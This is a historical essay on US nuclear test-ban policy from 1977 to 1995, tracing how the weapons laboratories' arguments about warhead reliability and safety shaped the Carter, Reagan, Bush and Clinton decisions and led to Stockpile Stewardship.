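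The directors also needed allies, because they had no vote in the committee that advised Carter. Their views reached it through Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs. Schlesinger brought up the three-year limit after Carter had settled on five years. The Chiefs would probably have opposed the treaty whatever the directors thought. They had opposed it in March 1977, partly because of its possible effects on military capability, and in November 1978 they disputed that a ban would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They preferred a new threshold that allowed tests of three to five kilotons. But the directors gave the Chiefs' position a technical basis that Vance and Warnke, neither of them a weapons scientist, could not easily challenge.

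SALT II was a separate obstacle to a test ban. Carter's advisers thought it much more important, and both treaties would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. In September 1978 Schlesinger warned of a confrontation with Congress, where opponents could draw on criticism from the Joint Chiefs and the laboratory directors. Brown also worried about SALT II and was interested in a lower testing threshold as an alternative to a ban. Brzezinski wanted to see whether the Soviet government would accept slower test-ban talks. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance*, Vance and Warnke urged Carter to preserve the momentum and take advantage of the Soviet leaders' readiness to agree. Here the laboratories had influence less through their advice to Carter than through what his advisers expected them to tell the Senate.

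The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any realistic chance of ratification. Herbert York, Livermore's first director and by then the American test-ban negotiator, later said that after the invasion "all was lost". The list of records in the Office of the Historian's *Comprehensive Test Ban; Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* shows that Carter's advisers still met about the ban in April and July 1980. In September they were discussing a high-yield Soviet test.

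The laboratories probably did the most damage to the treaty in the first half of 1978. Soviet negotiators had recently made large concessions, but the American government spent those months arguing about its own stockpile and then asked for a treaty of shorter duration than the one it had persuaded them to accept. The delay pushed the talks into the final stages of SALT II. Without the directors' objections, Carter might have had an agreement to send to the Senate before relations with the Soviet Union collapsed. It is much less certain that the Senate would have approved it, because the Joint Chiefs would still have opposed it.

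In November 1980, days after losing the election to Ronald Reagan, Carter approved an increase from 10 or 12 nuclear tests a year to about 20. He had asked for a programme that would prepare the country for a test ban, and Brzezinski and Press judged the laboratories' first plan "insufficiently responsive". The revised version included more research on boosting, better records of how warheads were made, and confidence tests of weapons from the production line. The laboratories wanted to go further, to 25 tests a year, and to increase the workforce from 7,400 to 8,100. Carter held the rate at about 20 and required the laboratories to be ready to stop testing if negotiators agreed on a ban.

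## The dispute over how many tests reliability needed, 1980–1992

Ronald Reagan never resumed Carter's test-ban talks. In February 1987 his administration repeated that the country would need some testing for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons, which meant that a comprehensive ban would have to wait for something close to disarmament. The reliability argument that had weakened Carter's treaty was now official policy, and members of Congress who wanted a ban set out to check whether it was correct.

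Opponents of a test ban often cited an unclassified study of faults in stockpiled warheads, published in 1983 by Jack Rosengren of R&D Associates, a defence contractor. Ray Kidder, a theoretical physicist at Livermore, reviewed the study's examples in *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report*. After Rosengren defended the study, Kidder replied in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* that nobody had needed a nuclear test to find or correct the problems in three of the warheads, the W56, W58 and W68.

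Other proposals sought a compromise. *U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Owens, 1987), a Heritage Foundation paper, described a bill in Congress to deny money for any test above one kiloton. *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987) suggested unlimited testing below one kiloton at a special site, plus an average of one test a year of up to 15 kilotons to check reliability. Three Livermore scientists replied that lowering the existing 150-kiloton limit would be undesirable and would distract from negotiated cuts in weapons.

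On 30 March 1987, five members of the House and Senator Edward Kennedy asked Roger Batzel, still Livermore's director, to let Kidder review the classified evidence. They wanted to know whether past faults showed a need for nuclear tests, or whether inspection, non-nuclear testing and rebuilding would be enough. Batzel agreed but warned them that Kidder had no recent responsibility for designing weapons or judging their reliability. He also commissioned a separate report from George Miller, who ran Livermore's weapons programme. The laboratory issued both reports that October.

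### Two answers from one laboratory

In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, Kidder concluded that the existing weapons deserved a high degree of confidence and were robust enough for the government to trust rebuilt copies without test explosions. Kidder examined the 14 faulty designs that opponents of a ban cited most often and found that they had little or no relevance to the 1987 stockpile.

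In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) reached the opposite conclusion. They wrote that experience showed that nuclear tests were needed to find and correct faults, and that inspection and rebuilding would definitely not be enough in the long term.

The two reports were closer on the short term. Miller and colleagues expected experienced staff to handle problems without tests about as well as they already did, until their judgement began to decay, perhaps after three to five years. Kidder did not think the government was ready to stop testing immediately. He recommended that DOE set up and fund a "Readiness Program" to prepare for maintaining the stockpile without tests. They disagreed mainly about what would happen once the people who had designed and tested the warheads were gone.

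### What the faults showed

The design laboratories had put 41 warhead designs into service since 1958, 25 from Los Alamos and 16 from Livermore. Miller and colleagues listed 15 that had needed further nuclear tests to identify or resolve a problem, and said that testing had revealed the problem in three-quarters of these cases, or about 11. They also acknowledged that engineers had fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test. The table is based on their account of the main faults.

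| Design | Problem | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| W45, B28/W49, B43, W44, W50, B57, W59 | Radioactive ageing affected performance more than expected | Nuclear tests of aged warheads; a W45 and a B43 each gave half the expected yield |
| W52 | A safer explosive, fitted during the moratorium, cut the yield to a fraction | Nuclear test after deployment |
| W47 | Corroded nuclear material and a jamming safety device | Inspection |
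| W47 | Vulnerability to missile defences | Nuclear effects test |
| W68 | Decomposing explosive | Inspection |
| W68, rebuilt | Lower yield than predicted | Nuclear test |
| W80 | The primary failed when cold | Nuclear test just before deployment |
| W84 | Lower yield than predicted | Nuclear test after a year in service |
| B61 | Poorer performance when cold | Nuclear test |
| W79 | A part too complex to make in time | Known before deployment |
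| "WXX" (identity secret) | A new concern about accidental explosion | Not public |

Seven of the 15 designs shared one problem, so the count of 15 overstates how often something new went wrong. But that problem is also the best evidence for Miller's side. Scientists could easily calculate how fast the radioactive material decayed, but they misjudged how the decay would affect the explosion, and inspecting the warhead would not have revealed the problem. Livermore needed five tests to establish the W45's true yields and a new maintenance procedure. By 1987 the laboratories understood the effect, and Miller and colleagues thought another fault shared by so many designs was much less likely, but they still worried about one because modern warheads used many of the same explosives and detonators.

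The dates in Miller's own chronology support Kidder's case. Nine of the 15 designs were in service by 1964, and many of those had been designed or altered around the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Critics of testing argued that a large fraction of the faulty weapons had gone into service without thorough testing, unlike the weapons of 1987. The W52 is the clearest example. After two accidents with its original explosive killed six people at Los Alamos in 1959, designers replaced the explosive and relied on calculations and non-nuclear experiments. They were so confident in the warhead that they did not test it promptly when the moratorium ended, and it entered the stockpile in April 1962 with too little yield to be useful.

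Miller and colleagues replied that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested". A typical design had fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime, too few to cover every temperature, age and form of attack. In each case, the experts had believed that the testing was adequate. The W80 had passed earlier nuclear tests, as well as non-nuclear tests in the cold, before its primary failed.

Both sides could cite the moratorium as evidence. Miller saw it as a trial run of a comprehensive ban that had left the country with faulty warheads. But the laboratories had introduced seven new designs during the moratorium, which they would not have done under a policy of keeping proven weapons unchanged. The W52 and the W80 are strong evidence against deploying a new or altered design without testing it, but much weaker evidence that a proven, unchanged design needs testing. Los Alamos Study Group's *No Serious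 Problems*, a later critique by campaigners, makes the same distinction and attributes serious reliability problems to untested design changes.

### Could anyone rebuild an old warhead exactly?

Kidder's plan therefore depended on the government being able to replace ageing warheads with close copies. Miller and colleagues repeated Batzel's argument that exact copies were impossible in practice, and added that factory workers knew things nobody had written down. They visited Lockheed, which had rebuilt the 1960s rocket motors of Britain's Polaris missiles. A replacement insulating material met the original specification but wore away faster when engineers fired a complete motor, so they had to make it thicker.

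The comparison is limited, because a test ban would still have allowed rocket motor firings and tests of a warhead's explosives, detonators and electronics. The difficulty was the nuclear explosion itself, for which the most relevant case was the W68, the warhead for the Poseidon missile.

Inspectors had found that the W68's explosive was decomposing and damaging the detonators. Rebuilding the warheads every five years with the same explosive would have been very expensive and disruptive for the Navy, so Livermore chose a more stable explosive that it had already tested in an early version of the W68. It also replaced some other materials because their makers had gone out of business. When Livermore exploded a rebuilt warhead under simulated extreme conditions, the yield was lower than predicted, and by 1987 the designers still could not explain why.

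Kidder maintained that this test had been unnecessary because inspection had found the fault, the replacement explosive was already known, and the lower yield was still acceptable. Miller and colleagues answered that the result had mattered in practice, since it was one reason Livermore advised against a Navy request to relax some maintenance procedures. They were also troubled that experienced designers had been wrong about a warhead they knew well, and asked how successors who had never tested a warhead could do better.

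These positions are compatible. The W68 test taught the laboratory something useful, but the Navy would still have had a working warhead without it. Kidder asked whether the weapons would work well enough, while Miller asked whether the laboratory could predict how they would work and certify them as confidently as before. Miller's standard is much harder to meet without tests, and by that standard even a test that found no problems was worthwhile. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that successful tests looked avoidable in hindsight, but said that only the tests had given them confidence.

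### Why small margins mattered

How much an unexplained change matters depends on the warhead's margin, the amount by which the primary's expected yield exceeds the minimum needed to ignite the secondary. Suppose a secondary needs six kilotons. A primary designed to give seven has a margin of one kiloton, and if its yield falls by a quarter, to 5.25 kilotons, the weapon fails. A primary designed to give ten would still produce 7.5 kilotons after the same loss, and the secondary would ignite. In the early 1980s, a test of one warhead did give a primary yield 25% lower than expected, possibly because of the size of the particles in its explosive.

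Miller and colleagues wrote that the laboratories had often designed warheads "on the margin" to get the most yield for their weight. Lighter warheads let missiles fly further and let submarines and aircraft carry more of them. The Department of Defense ranked nuclear safety first among its requirements, size and weight second, and reliability fourth. In 1982 it added that a warhead should last well and be easy to copy, but it called this desirable and did not rank it. Designers could make a primary more tolerant by adding plutonium, explosive or tritium, the radioactive gas used in boosting, but the warhead would be heavier and might not fit existing missiles.

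The need for tests therefore resulted partly from earlier choices about weapons. Some critics went further and accused the laboratories of deliberately designing warheads that would need testing. A committee advising the University of California on the laboratories rejected this charge in July 1987. Its members included Herbert York, Carter's test-ban negotiator, and Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's former staff secretary. The committee agreed with Miller that the laboratories would have had less confidence in the stockpile without tests. It also found that they could design more robust warheads if the military made endurance a high priority and accepted the extra weight and cost.

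Later advisers recommended larger margins even for existing warheads. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) repeats advice from 2002 that larger margins are among the most important ways to maintain confidence.

Margins also affected the argument over a lower testing limit. A one-kiloton test could let designers practice some of their skills, but Miller and colleagues said it could not reliably show whether a primary would boost properly and reach full yield. Their calculations suggested that even 15 kilotons, the limit Feiveson and colleagues had proposed for the annual reliability test, was too low to give definitive data on many secondaries. They wanted more tests before accepting any new limit.

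Few tests had been checks of the existing stockpile, however, as the three dissenters of 1978 had pointed out. Christopher Toal, who campaigned for a ban in Alaska, wrote in a newspaper column in early 1989 that only eight of 300 American tests since 1970 were meant to ensure that a warhead would explode as predicted. His figure needs some caution because he was a campaigner and because it depends on what counts as a reliability test, but the American Physical Society (APS) also states that few underground explosions were explicitly for this purpose. Miller and colleagues argued that the other tests supported reliability indirectly, by training the people who judged faults. Reliability alone could hardly justify the testing rate of the 1980s, and the laboratories had other reasons to want tests.

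### The X-ray laser

The most ambitious new project was Livermore's X-ray laser, a weapon meant to destroy missiles in flight. A nuclear bomb would heat thin rods around it, which would emit narrow beams of X-rays in the instant before the explosion destroyed them. Edward Teller promoted the idea to the White House, and it became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that Reagan announced in March 1983. Developing the laser required nuclear explosions, so a comprehensive test ban would have stopped the project.

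Claims about the project went well beyond its results. In December 1983 Teller told Reagan's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, then head of Livermore's weapons programme, thought this badly misleading and drafted a correction, but Batzel would not let him send it. Woodruff resigned from the post in 1985, and Miller succeeded him. Scientists also found that the instruments had made the beam appear brighter than it was. The government eventually abandoned the project without building a weapon.

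Carter's 1980 plan called for extra tests to study reliability. A review panel that included Harold Agnew and Carson Mark, who had been on opposite sides in 1978, agreed that the programme would increase confidence in the stockpile under a ban. But according to Miller and colleagues, research on bomb-powered beam weapons then absorbed most of the additional testing resources for seven years. Livermore had to cut back the one or two tests a year that it had devoted to the basic physics of reliability. By 1987 Miller and colleagues were describing the beam research mainly as a way to learn what the Soviet Union might build.

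Miller wanted Congress to pay for a new programme like the one of 1980, so Livermore's weapons managers did not consider the X-ray laser a good use of the tests. The Reagan administration had set the priorities, though Livermore's Edward Teller had done more than anyone to sell the laser. The government spent its extra tests on a new weapon, so it was not acting as if reliability were its most urgent problem.

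The prospect of new weapons was also an argument for ending tests. In *Third Generation Nuclear Weapons and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a December 1986 issue of the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, the former bomb designer Theodore Taylor warned that continued testing would produce dangerous innovations and leave both superpowers struggling to maintain even their existing, insecure positions.

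### Safety and the Drell panel

By 1990 the Cold War was ending and demand for new warheads had fallen. That spring the laboratories recommended keeping SRAM-A nuclear missiles off bombers on runway alert and urgently modifying nuclear artillery shells in Europe. Von Hippel, in *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, called safety the third main argument against a test ban, after concealed tests and warhead reliability.

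The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to investigate. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel, with Charles Townes of Berkeley and John Foster, the former Livermore director who had opposed the 1963 treaty. They reported in December 1990. Kidder had sent Congress a separate assessment in September, and his findings about the dangers broadly matched the panel's.

The worst possible accident was an unintended nuclear explosion. Since 1968 the government had required new warheads to be "one-point safe", meaning that if an impact or fire set off the chemical explosive at one point, there would be no significant nuclear yield. New three-dimensional supercomputer calculations had shown that some warheads did not meet this standard. Kidder identified the artillery shells as the problem and noted that a mechanical device, such as a neutron-absorbing wire kept inside the pit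 until shortly before use, could make suspect warheads safe. The discovery counted against the view that only tests could reveal serious faults, although the computer models relied on data from earlier tests.

In an accident, the explosive was more likely to scatter plutonium over a wide area, as had happened when nuclear-armed B-52 bombers crashed in 1966 and 1968. Insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to set off by accident, greatly reduces this risk, but at the start of 1990 only a quarter of the stockpile had it. It behaves differently from ordinary explosive, so the laboratories had to redesign and test a primary before using it. The Drell panel also wanted all warheads loaded on aircraft to have fire-resistant pits, which can contain molten plutonium for several hours in a fuel fire.

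How many tests this would take depended on how much safety the government wanted. Kidder thought a modest number would be enough for warheads then in development, and pointed out that the government could reduce some risks without testing, by modernising electrical systems and no longer flying nuclear weapons in peacetime. The Drell panel went further and urged aggressive study of entirely new designs, such as a warhead that kept its plutonium in a hardened container, away from the explosive, until just before it reached its target. Kidder warned that this would require a very large number of tests and doubted that it was worth the cost.

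Von Hippel attributed the difference mainly to Kidder's belief that a test ban was an important goal, a question the Drell panel had not addressed. The dangers were real, and the laboratories had been willing to criticise weapons they had designed. But the safety argument against a ban had a weakness, because the government could list the safety improvements it wanted, count the tests they required and stop after those tests, whereas weapons would go on ageing indefinitely. In September 1991 President Bush announced deep cuts that included the nuclear artillery shells, which were among the least safe weapons. That December Kidder estimated how many tests a specific set of upgrades to the remaining warheads would need, according to FAS's *Reports by Ray Kidder*.

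### The law of 1992

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in October 1991, two months before it dissolved. Russia continued the halt, and France suspended testing in April 1992. The Bush administration tried to avert a congressional ban by limiting US testing. In July 1992 it said it would test only for safety and reliability, and expected to conduct no more than six tests a year for the next five years.

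Congress wanted a definite end to nuclear testing. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached an amendment requiring one to a spending bill that also paid for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, a project Bush supported. He signed the bill on 2 October 1992, a month before the presidential election. The United States had conducted its last nuclear test on 23 September.

The amendment stopped all tests until 1 July 1993. After that the government could conduct up to five tests a year and 15 in all, provided it first gave Congress a plan for the tests and for reaching a comprehensive ban. The tests were mainly for fitting warheads with modern safety features. One a year could check reliability if the president certified that it was vital and Congress did not object, and one a year could be a British test. After 30 September 1996 the United States could not test unless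 another country did.

This was close to the compromise that supporters of a ban had been proposing since 1987. It gave the laboratories a limited number of tests for the safety improvements they had said were urgent, and very few for reliability. Siegfried Hecker and John Nuckolls, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, still argued that the country needed to keep testing. Miller and colleagues had already argued that no amount of preparation would prevent a loss of confidence under a ban, so from the laboratories' point of view the fixed date in 1996 was the most serious defect.

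Bush called the testing provision "highly objectionable" when he signed it. He said it unwisely restricted the number and purpose of tests, and made future testing depend on what another country did rather than on American security. In January 1993, on its last full day in office, his administration told Congress that it could not design a responsible test programme within the law's limits and asked for the law to be changed.

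Until then, supporters of testing had only needed to block a treaty, which a third of the Senate could do. Now testing would end in 1996 unless another country tested first or they persuaded Congress to pass a new law. The laboratories could still bargain over how to use the 15 tests, whether a ban would permit very small explosions, and what work and money they would receive when testing stopped.

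## The Stockpile Stewardship bargain, 1993–1996

Bill Clinton had campaigned for a comprehensive test ban. When he took office in January 1993, he had to decide whether to carry out any of the 15 tests that the 1992 law allowed before the 1996 cut-off. On 3 March his national security adviser, Anthony Lake, ordered a review in the White House's *Presidential Review Directive/NSC-19* (1993). Lake asked how many tests the arsenal needed and what faults to expect 10, 20 and 30 years after the last one. Although the administration had not yet decided to stop testing, he also asked what a ban would do to the laboratories and how the government could maintain the "physics competence" of its weapon designers.

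Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019) explains that the laboratories first had to recommend any tests they thought necessary, then seek the energy secretary's approval. According to von Hippel's *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (1995), White House staff worked mostly with the laboratories and the Pentagon, and drew up a plan to use all 15 permitted tests. Down To Earth's *US abandons plans to test weapons* (1993) put the number at nine. Most of the national security agencies also wanted the eventual treaty to permit explosions of up to one kiloton. That proposal was dropped after somebody leaked it to The Washington Post and the senators behind the 1992 law sent Clinton a stern letter.

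Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, put the test plan on hold until she understood it better. In May she held two classified sessions to hear both sides. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had campaigned for a ban for years, spoke against the tests. He thought the case for them was extremely weak because there were no known problems to fix. One argument for the tests was that the Senate might reject a treaty if the government had not carried any out, because the laboratories had said for so long that they needed safety and reliability tests.

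O'Leary turned the laboratories down and decided against testing, which von Hippel says none of her predecessors had been willing to do. He traces Stockpile Stewardship, a very costly programme to maintain the laboratories' competence and funding without tests, to that decision, and says it began to take shape at the same meeting. Von Hippel took one side in the argument, but he attended the meeting.

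Clinton (1993), in *The President's Radio Address*, announced the result on 3 July. He said the existing weapons were safe and reliable, and that more tests could improve them somewhat but would encourage other countries to resume testing and undercut American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He extended the moratorium at least until the end of September 1994, provided no other country tested, and promised to "explore other means" of maintaining confidence in the arsenal. After China tested in early October, Clinton told DOE to prepare to test in 1994, but he never ordered a test.

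### The plan

After the radio address, a task force from DOE and the Department of Defense wrote a plan to compensate for the effects of a ban. It reported on 19 August, and Clinton adopted the plan on 3 November in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-15* (1993). He ordered more money for research and new experimental facilities, and a long-term commitment to support them. He also ordered that until fiscal year 1996 DOE had to remain able to resume testing within six months, and after that within two to three years.

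The programme would go ahead whether or not Clinton asked Congress for tests in 1994, so at this stage the laboratories did not have to accept a ban to get it.

Congress gave the programme a legal basis in section 3138 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1994, which ordered the preservation of the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service reproduces the list, which begins with weapons design. The law therefore required the government to keep people who could design new warheads, even though none were planned.

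Victor Reis became the assistant secretary of energy in charge of the weapons programme in August 1993, the month the task force reported. He is unlikely to have originated the whole idea, but he turned it into a programme that the laboratories would support. In *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (Spivey, 2020), an interview with Los Alamos's magazine, Reis recalled asking each laboratory director for a senior weapons designer and a senior scientist. He took the six to a private "truth-be-told" meeting and told them that they were unlikely to build or test any more new weapons, and that their task was to work out how to look after the existing ones.

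Reis and colleagues name the six as John Immele and John Browne of Los Alamos, George Miller and Dick Fortner of Livermore, and Roger Hagengruber and Gerry Yonas of Sandia. Miller, one of the most prominent opponents of a ban, had led Livermore's 1987 report to Congress in defence of testing and was now helping to plan for a world without tests.

Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, explained the reasoning in a 2001 interview with the historian Richard Rhodes (*Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Confidence in the weapons rested on the people who had designed and tested them, and it would decline as those people retired or died. The laboratories would therefore build new tools for judging warheads while the experienced designers and testers could still try the tools and check the results. If the tools were ready in time, younger scientists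 could rely on them later. Hecker expected confidence to remain acceptable but never to return to the level that testing had provided.

Roger Batzel had argued in 1977, and Miller in 1987, that designers who never tested would lose their judgement without noticing. The planners agreed, and proposed to train the next generation of designers on experiments and simulations instead of nuclear tests.

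They recommended a major new facility for each laboratory. Livermore would get the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser, and Los Alamos would get an X-ray machine for photographing mock primaries as they imploded. Sandia would get a complex for making microelectronics and other components. Hecker compared the facilities to the department store that anchors a shopping mall. He said in *Happy birthday, Victor Reis!* (Gibson and Spivey, 2025) that Reis thought each laboratory ought to have "a Nordstroms".

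Each laboratory would also have its own supercomputer. The planners estimated that within ten years they would need machines 10,000 times faster than the best of 1993, so computing speed would have to double about every nine months, twice as fast as the industry expected. Experiments in Nevada would continue but would be subcritical, meaning they shock plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

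There were technical reasons for distributing the facilities among the laboratories this way, but it was also good politics. The laboratories had been rivals for 40 years, and a plan that gave a major facility to only one of them would probably have split them. Each of the three facilities extended a project already under way at its laboratory.

The planners put the cost at $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years. Reis and colleagues write that there would be "no so-called peace dividend", since testing had cost about as much. That comparison is loose, because Reis's figure for the testing programme probably includes much more than the tests. In fiscal year 1977, the government expected to spend about $620 million on weapons research, testing and facilities, or roughly $1.5 billion in 1993 prices, though spending grew in the 1980s.

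Reis says he won the laboratories over by presenting the problem as a very difficult piece of science, which he thought they would be unable to resist. He believes they were sceptical at first but "willing to give it their best shot if resources were available". His remark about resources is more credible because he was telling the story of his own success in a magazine published by one of the laboratories, and so had good reason to stress the science instead.

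### How small an explosion?

The plan left open whether a treaty should allow very small nuclear explosions. From the start of negotiations at Geneva in early 1994, the United States wanted to ban everything except hydronuclear experiments, in which a chain reaction begins but releases less energy than four pounds of TNT. Los Alamos had carried out such experiments during the 1958–1961 moratorium and learned important things about safety from them.

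Von Hippel had helped create this exemption. In O'Leary's sessions he had argued that hydronuclear experiments could provide the essential information sought from the few proposed tests that seemed justified. He came to regret it, because other countries then asked for larger exemptions. According to IEER (2012), an American research institute, Russia wanted a few tens of tons and France several hundred. China wanted several hundred tons if there were any exceptions, because it thought a lower limit would favour the superpowers.

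The American government was also divided. In the spring of 1995 the three laboratory directors met O'Leary, Reis and senior officers in Omaha at the headquarters of Strategic Command, which was responsible for nuclear forces. Hecker recalled that at this "Confidence Conference" they discussed what the laboratories could learn from tests at each yield. He said that most participants favoured a limit of a few hundred tons, but O'Leary did not.

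| Limit | Who wanted it | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | Most US national security agencies in 1993 | Most of the work needed to keep existing weapons safe and reliable, in the directors' view |
| 500 tons | The Pentagon in 1995, for emergencies | Igniting the boost gas in a primary and seeing it begin to burn |
| Tens of tons | Russia | Studying the fission that comes before boosting |
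| 4 pounds | The United States at Geneva until August 1995 | Checking that an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion |

The laboratories were asking to test at much lower yields than in 1987, when Miller and his colleagues had considered even 15 kilotons too low for some purposes. In 1995, Hecker and others thought they could do most of what they needed at one kiloton by extrapolating from past tests. Better calculations and the end of work on new weapons, which had needed the largest tests, may each explain part of the change. But the laboratories had also lost any realistic chance of a higher limit. They disagreed about the lowest yields, since Livermore considered hydronuclear experiments less important than Los Alamos did.

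That summer JASON, a group of independent, mostly academic scientists who advise the government on classified technical questions, studied the same choices. Sidney Drell, who had led the 1990 safety panel, chaired the study. The other members included Richard Garwin, one of the dissenters of 1978, and the veteran weapon designers Seymour Sack of Livermore and John Richter of Los Alamos. They reported on 3 August 1995.

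JASON concluded that the country could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep. The primaries all had adequate margins, which the laboratories could increase by simple means such as adjusting the boost gas or replacing it more often. Most past faults that had needed nuclear tests resulted from incomplete or inadequate design work, and the designers had since corrected them.

The panel's argument about 500-ton tests was the most important part of the study. In a test of that size, designers can see boosting begin and can sometimes use the result to estimate the full yield of an identical primary. But the result is not direct evidence about a primary that a factory rebuilds 20 years later with slightly different materials, so the laboratories would have to test the rebuilt one too. Such tests would therefore help maintain the stockpile only if they continued indefinitely, and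 a treaty that allowed this would no longer be a comprehensive ban.

JASON saw little value in smaller explosions. A test of up to 100 tons gave only a partial and possibly misleading picture of how a primary would perform. Engineers have to alter a primary drastically to keep the yield of a hydronuclear experiment below four pounds, so the result is of little use for judging small changes in a real one. If a very serious fault appeared, the laboratories might have to test above about ten kilotons, which none of the proposed exemptions would have permitted.

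The middle options thus lost most of their technical justification. The panel preferred a permanent treaty that the United States could leave in an emergency. Its conditions were that the government steadily support a programme like the one DOE was planning and continue to refrain from developing new designs. Independent scientists had now endorsed Stockpile Stewardship as necessary, though their conclusions did not include an estimate of its cost.

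### What the directors told the general

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Shalikashvili, still had to make his own recommendation to Clinton. Reis says he suggested that the general ask the laboratory directors face to face whether they could maintain the stockpile without testing. Reis had been working with the directors for nearly two years and probably had a good idea of what they would say.

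He and Charles Curtis, O'Leary's deputy, took Hecker, Bruce Tarter of Livermore and Al Narath of Sandia to the Pentagon that summer. Hecker remembers being asked a slightly different question, whether they absolutely had to test to keep the weapons safe and reliable. He replied that he could not honestly say yes, but added at once that he could not promise the weapons would stay safe and reliable without tests.

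The wording mattered because nobody could prove whether testing was necessary. A director with doubts could truthfully say no to both questions. Shalikashvili asked whether testing was essential, so Hecker's doubts counted in favour of trying to do without it. They would have counted against a ban if the general had asked for a guarantee. Hecker believed that if the directors had said they had to test, Shalikashvili would have had almost no choice but to recommend testing.

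In early August, Curtis and Reis telephoned Hecker, told him that Clinton had chosen zero yield, and asked whether he would support the decision. Hecker was the longest-serving of the three directors, and Tarter had been in his post for only about a year. Hecker told them that testing was the best way to keep weapons safe and reliable. If the president decided for other reasons not to test, he would support that, and Los Alamos would do everything in its power to show that tests were unnecessary. But he was not a proponent of the treaty and did not want the administration to present him as one.

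Hecker accepted the decision mainly out of concern for the laboratories' future. Some supporters of testing wanted a few explosions a year to check the existing weapons. He feared that this would turn Los Alamos into the "Jiffy Lube of the nuclear weapons business", after the chain of oil-change garages. Its staff would carry out routine checks but be unable to solve a difficult problem. He would have liked both a vigorous research programme and an occasional test, but if he had to choose, he preferred the research programme because it would attract clever people.

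Hecker's reasoning fits both a technical and an institutional explanation of the laboratories' behaviour. He argued that the country's security depended on the quality of its weapons scientists, and the programme he thought would secure it was also the one that would most benefit his laboratory. By 1995 he did not believe anyone would let him return to frequent testing, so the realistic alternative to Stockpile Stewardship was a handful of tests and perhaps much less research.

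Hecker also had a personal stake in how he told the story. By 2001 he had heard people say he had sold out, and he wanted to show that he had given the same honest answer throughout. He was also still doing plutonium research for the programme. But he readily admitted that he had lobbied for its budget and would rather have kept some tests, so his account does more than defend his own conduct.

### Zero yield

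On 11 August 1995, Clinton said that the United States would insist on banning every nuclear explosion, however small (Clinton, 1995, *Remarks Announcing Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*). The directors' advice was central to his written explanation, which said that the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him "we can meet the challenge of maintaining our nuclear deterrent" through Stockpile Stewardship (Clinton, 1995, *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*). This was more confident than anything Hecker remembers saying. He had promised to try but warned that he could not guarantee success.

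Robert Bell, the National Security Council official in charge of arms control, explained the decision to reporters in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). He said every agency agreed that no tests would be necessary once the new programme was fully working, in about ten years. The Pentagon worried about the years before that, and wanted the right to test at up to 500 tons if the laboratories found a fault in an indispensable warhead and had to re-engineer the whole design.

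The other countries at Geneva were very unlikely to agree. The conference worked by consensus, so any one of them could block a treaty that let the nuclear powers continue testing. A limit of 500 tons is also about 250,000 times higher than one of four pounds, and much harder to describe as a ban. Clinton therefore proposed withdrawing from the treaty in the same emergency. By JASON's reasoning, withdrawal was also the better technical answer, because a fault that serious might have required a test much larger than 500 tons.

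Bell said nobody had been overruled and called the decision a unanimous recommendation, but The Independent reported that Clinton had overruled his Pentagon advisers. The Pentagon had clearly lost the argument over 500 tons, but it accepted a package that gave it something in return.

Foreign events also helped the case for a zero-yield ban. At a conference in May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed to finish a test ban by 1996, and countries without nuclear weapons were pressing the United States to stop testing. Just before the conference, the administration had dropped a proposal to let any country leave the test ban after ten years without giving a reason. On 10 August France, which was about to begin a last series of tests in the Pacific, indicated that it would also accept a zero-yield ban.

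"Zero" is not literally accurate, because plutonium constantly gives off some neutrons and Livermore's planned laser would produce tiny fusion explosions. Hecker said that, as far as he knew, nobody had strictly defined everything that was allowed. Negotiators simply understood that laser fusion and subcritical experiments could continue and that hydronuclear experiments could not. Livermore's new facility depended on the exception for lasers.

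### The six safeguards

Clinton attached six safeguards to his support for the treaty, on the model of those of 1963. The Department of Energy (2015) lists them in the form that Clinton later sent to the Senate:

- **Safeguard A:** a Stockpile Stewardship programme, including a broad range of experiments, to ensure a high level of confidence in the weapons.
- **Safeguard B:** modern laboratories, with research programmes that will attract and keep scientists.
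- **Safeguard C:** the basic capability to resume nuclear tests if the treaty ceases to bind the United States.
- **Safeguard D:** continued research to improve the monitoring of the treaty.
- **Safeguard E:** better intelligence on nuclear weapons and related programmes around the world.
- **Safeguard F:** an understanding that the president, in consultation with Congress, would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if the government could no longer certify a critical type of weapon.

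Safeguard B repeated the 1963 promise almost word for word, but Safeguard A had changed completely. In 1963 it called for aggressive underground testing, and it still called for continuing tests when the Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990. It now called for the Stockpile Stewardship programme, which would replace testing.

Safeguard F was new, and it worked with an annual review. Until then, a laboratory director had certified a warhead once, when it entered the stockpile. Hecker had told Shalikashvili that it would be very hard for a future director to go to a president, unasked, and say that he had lost confidence in a weapon. According to Hecker, Shalikashvili's solution was to ask every year. Reis also credits Shalikashvili with the idea.

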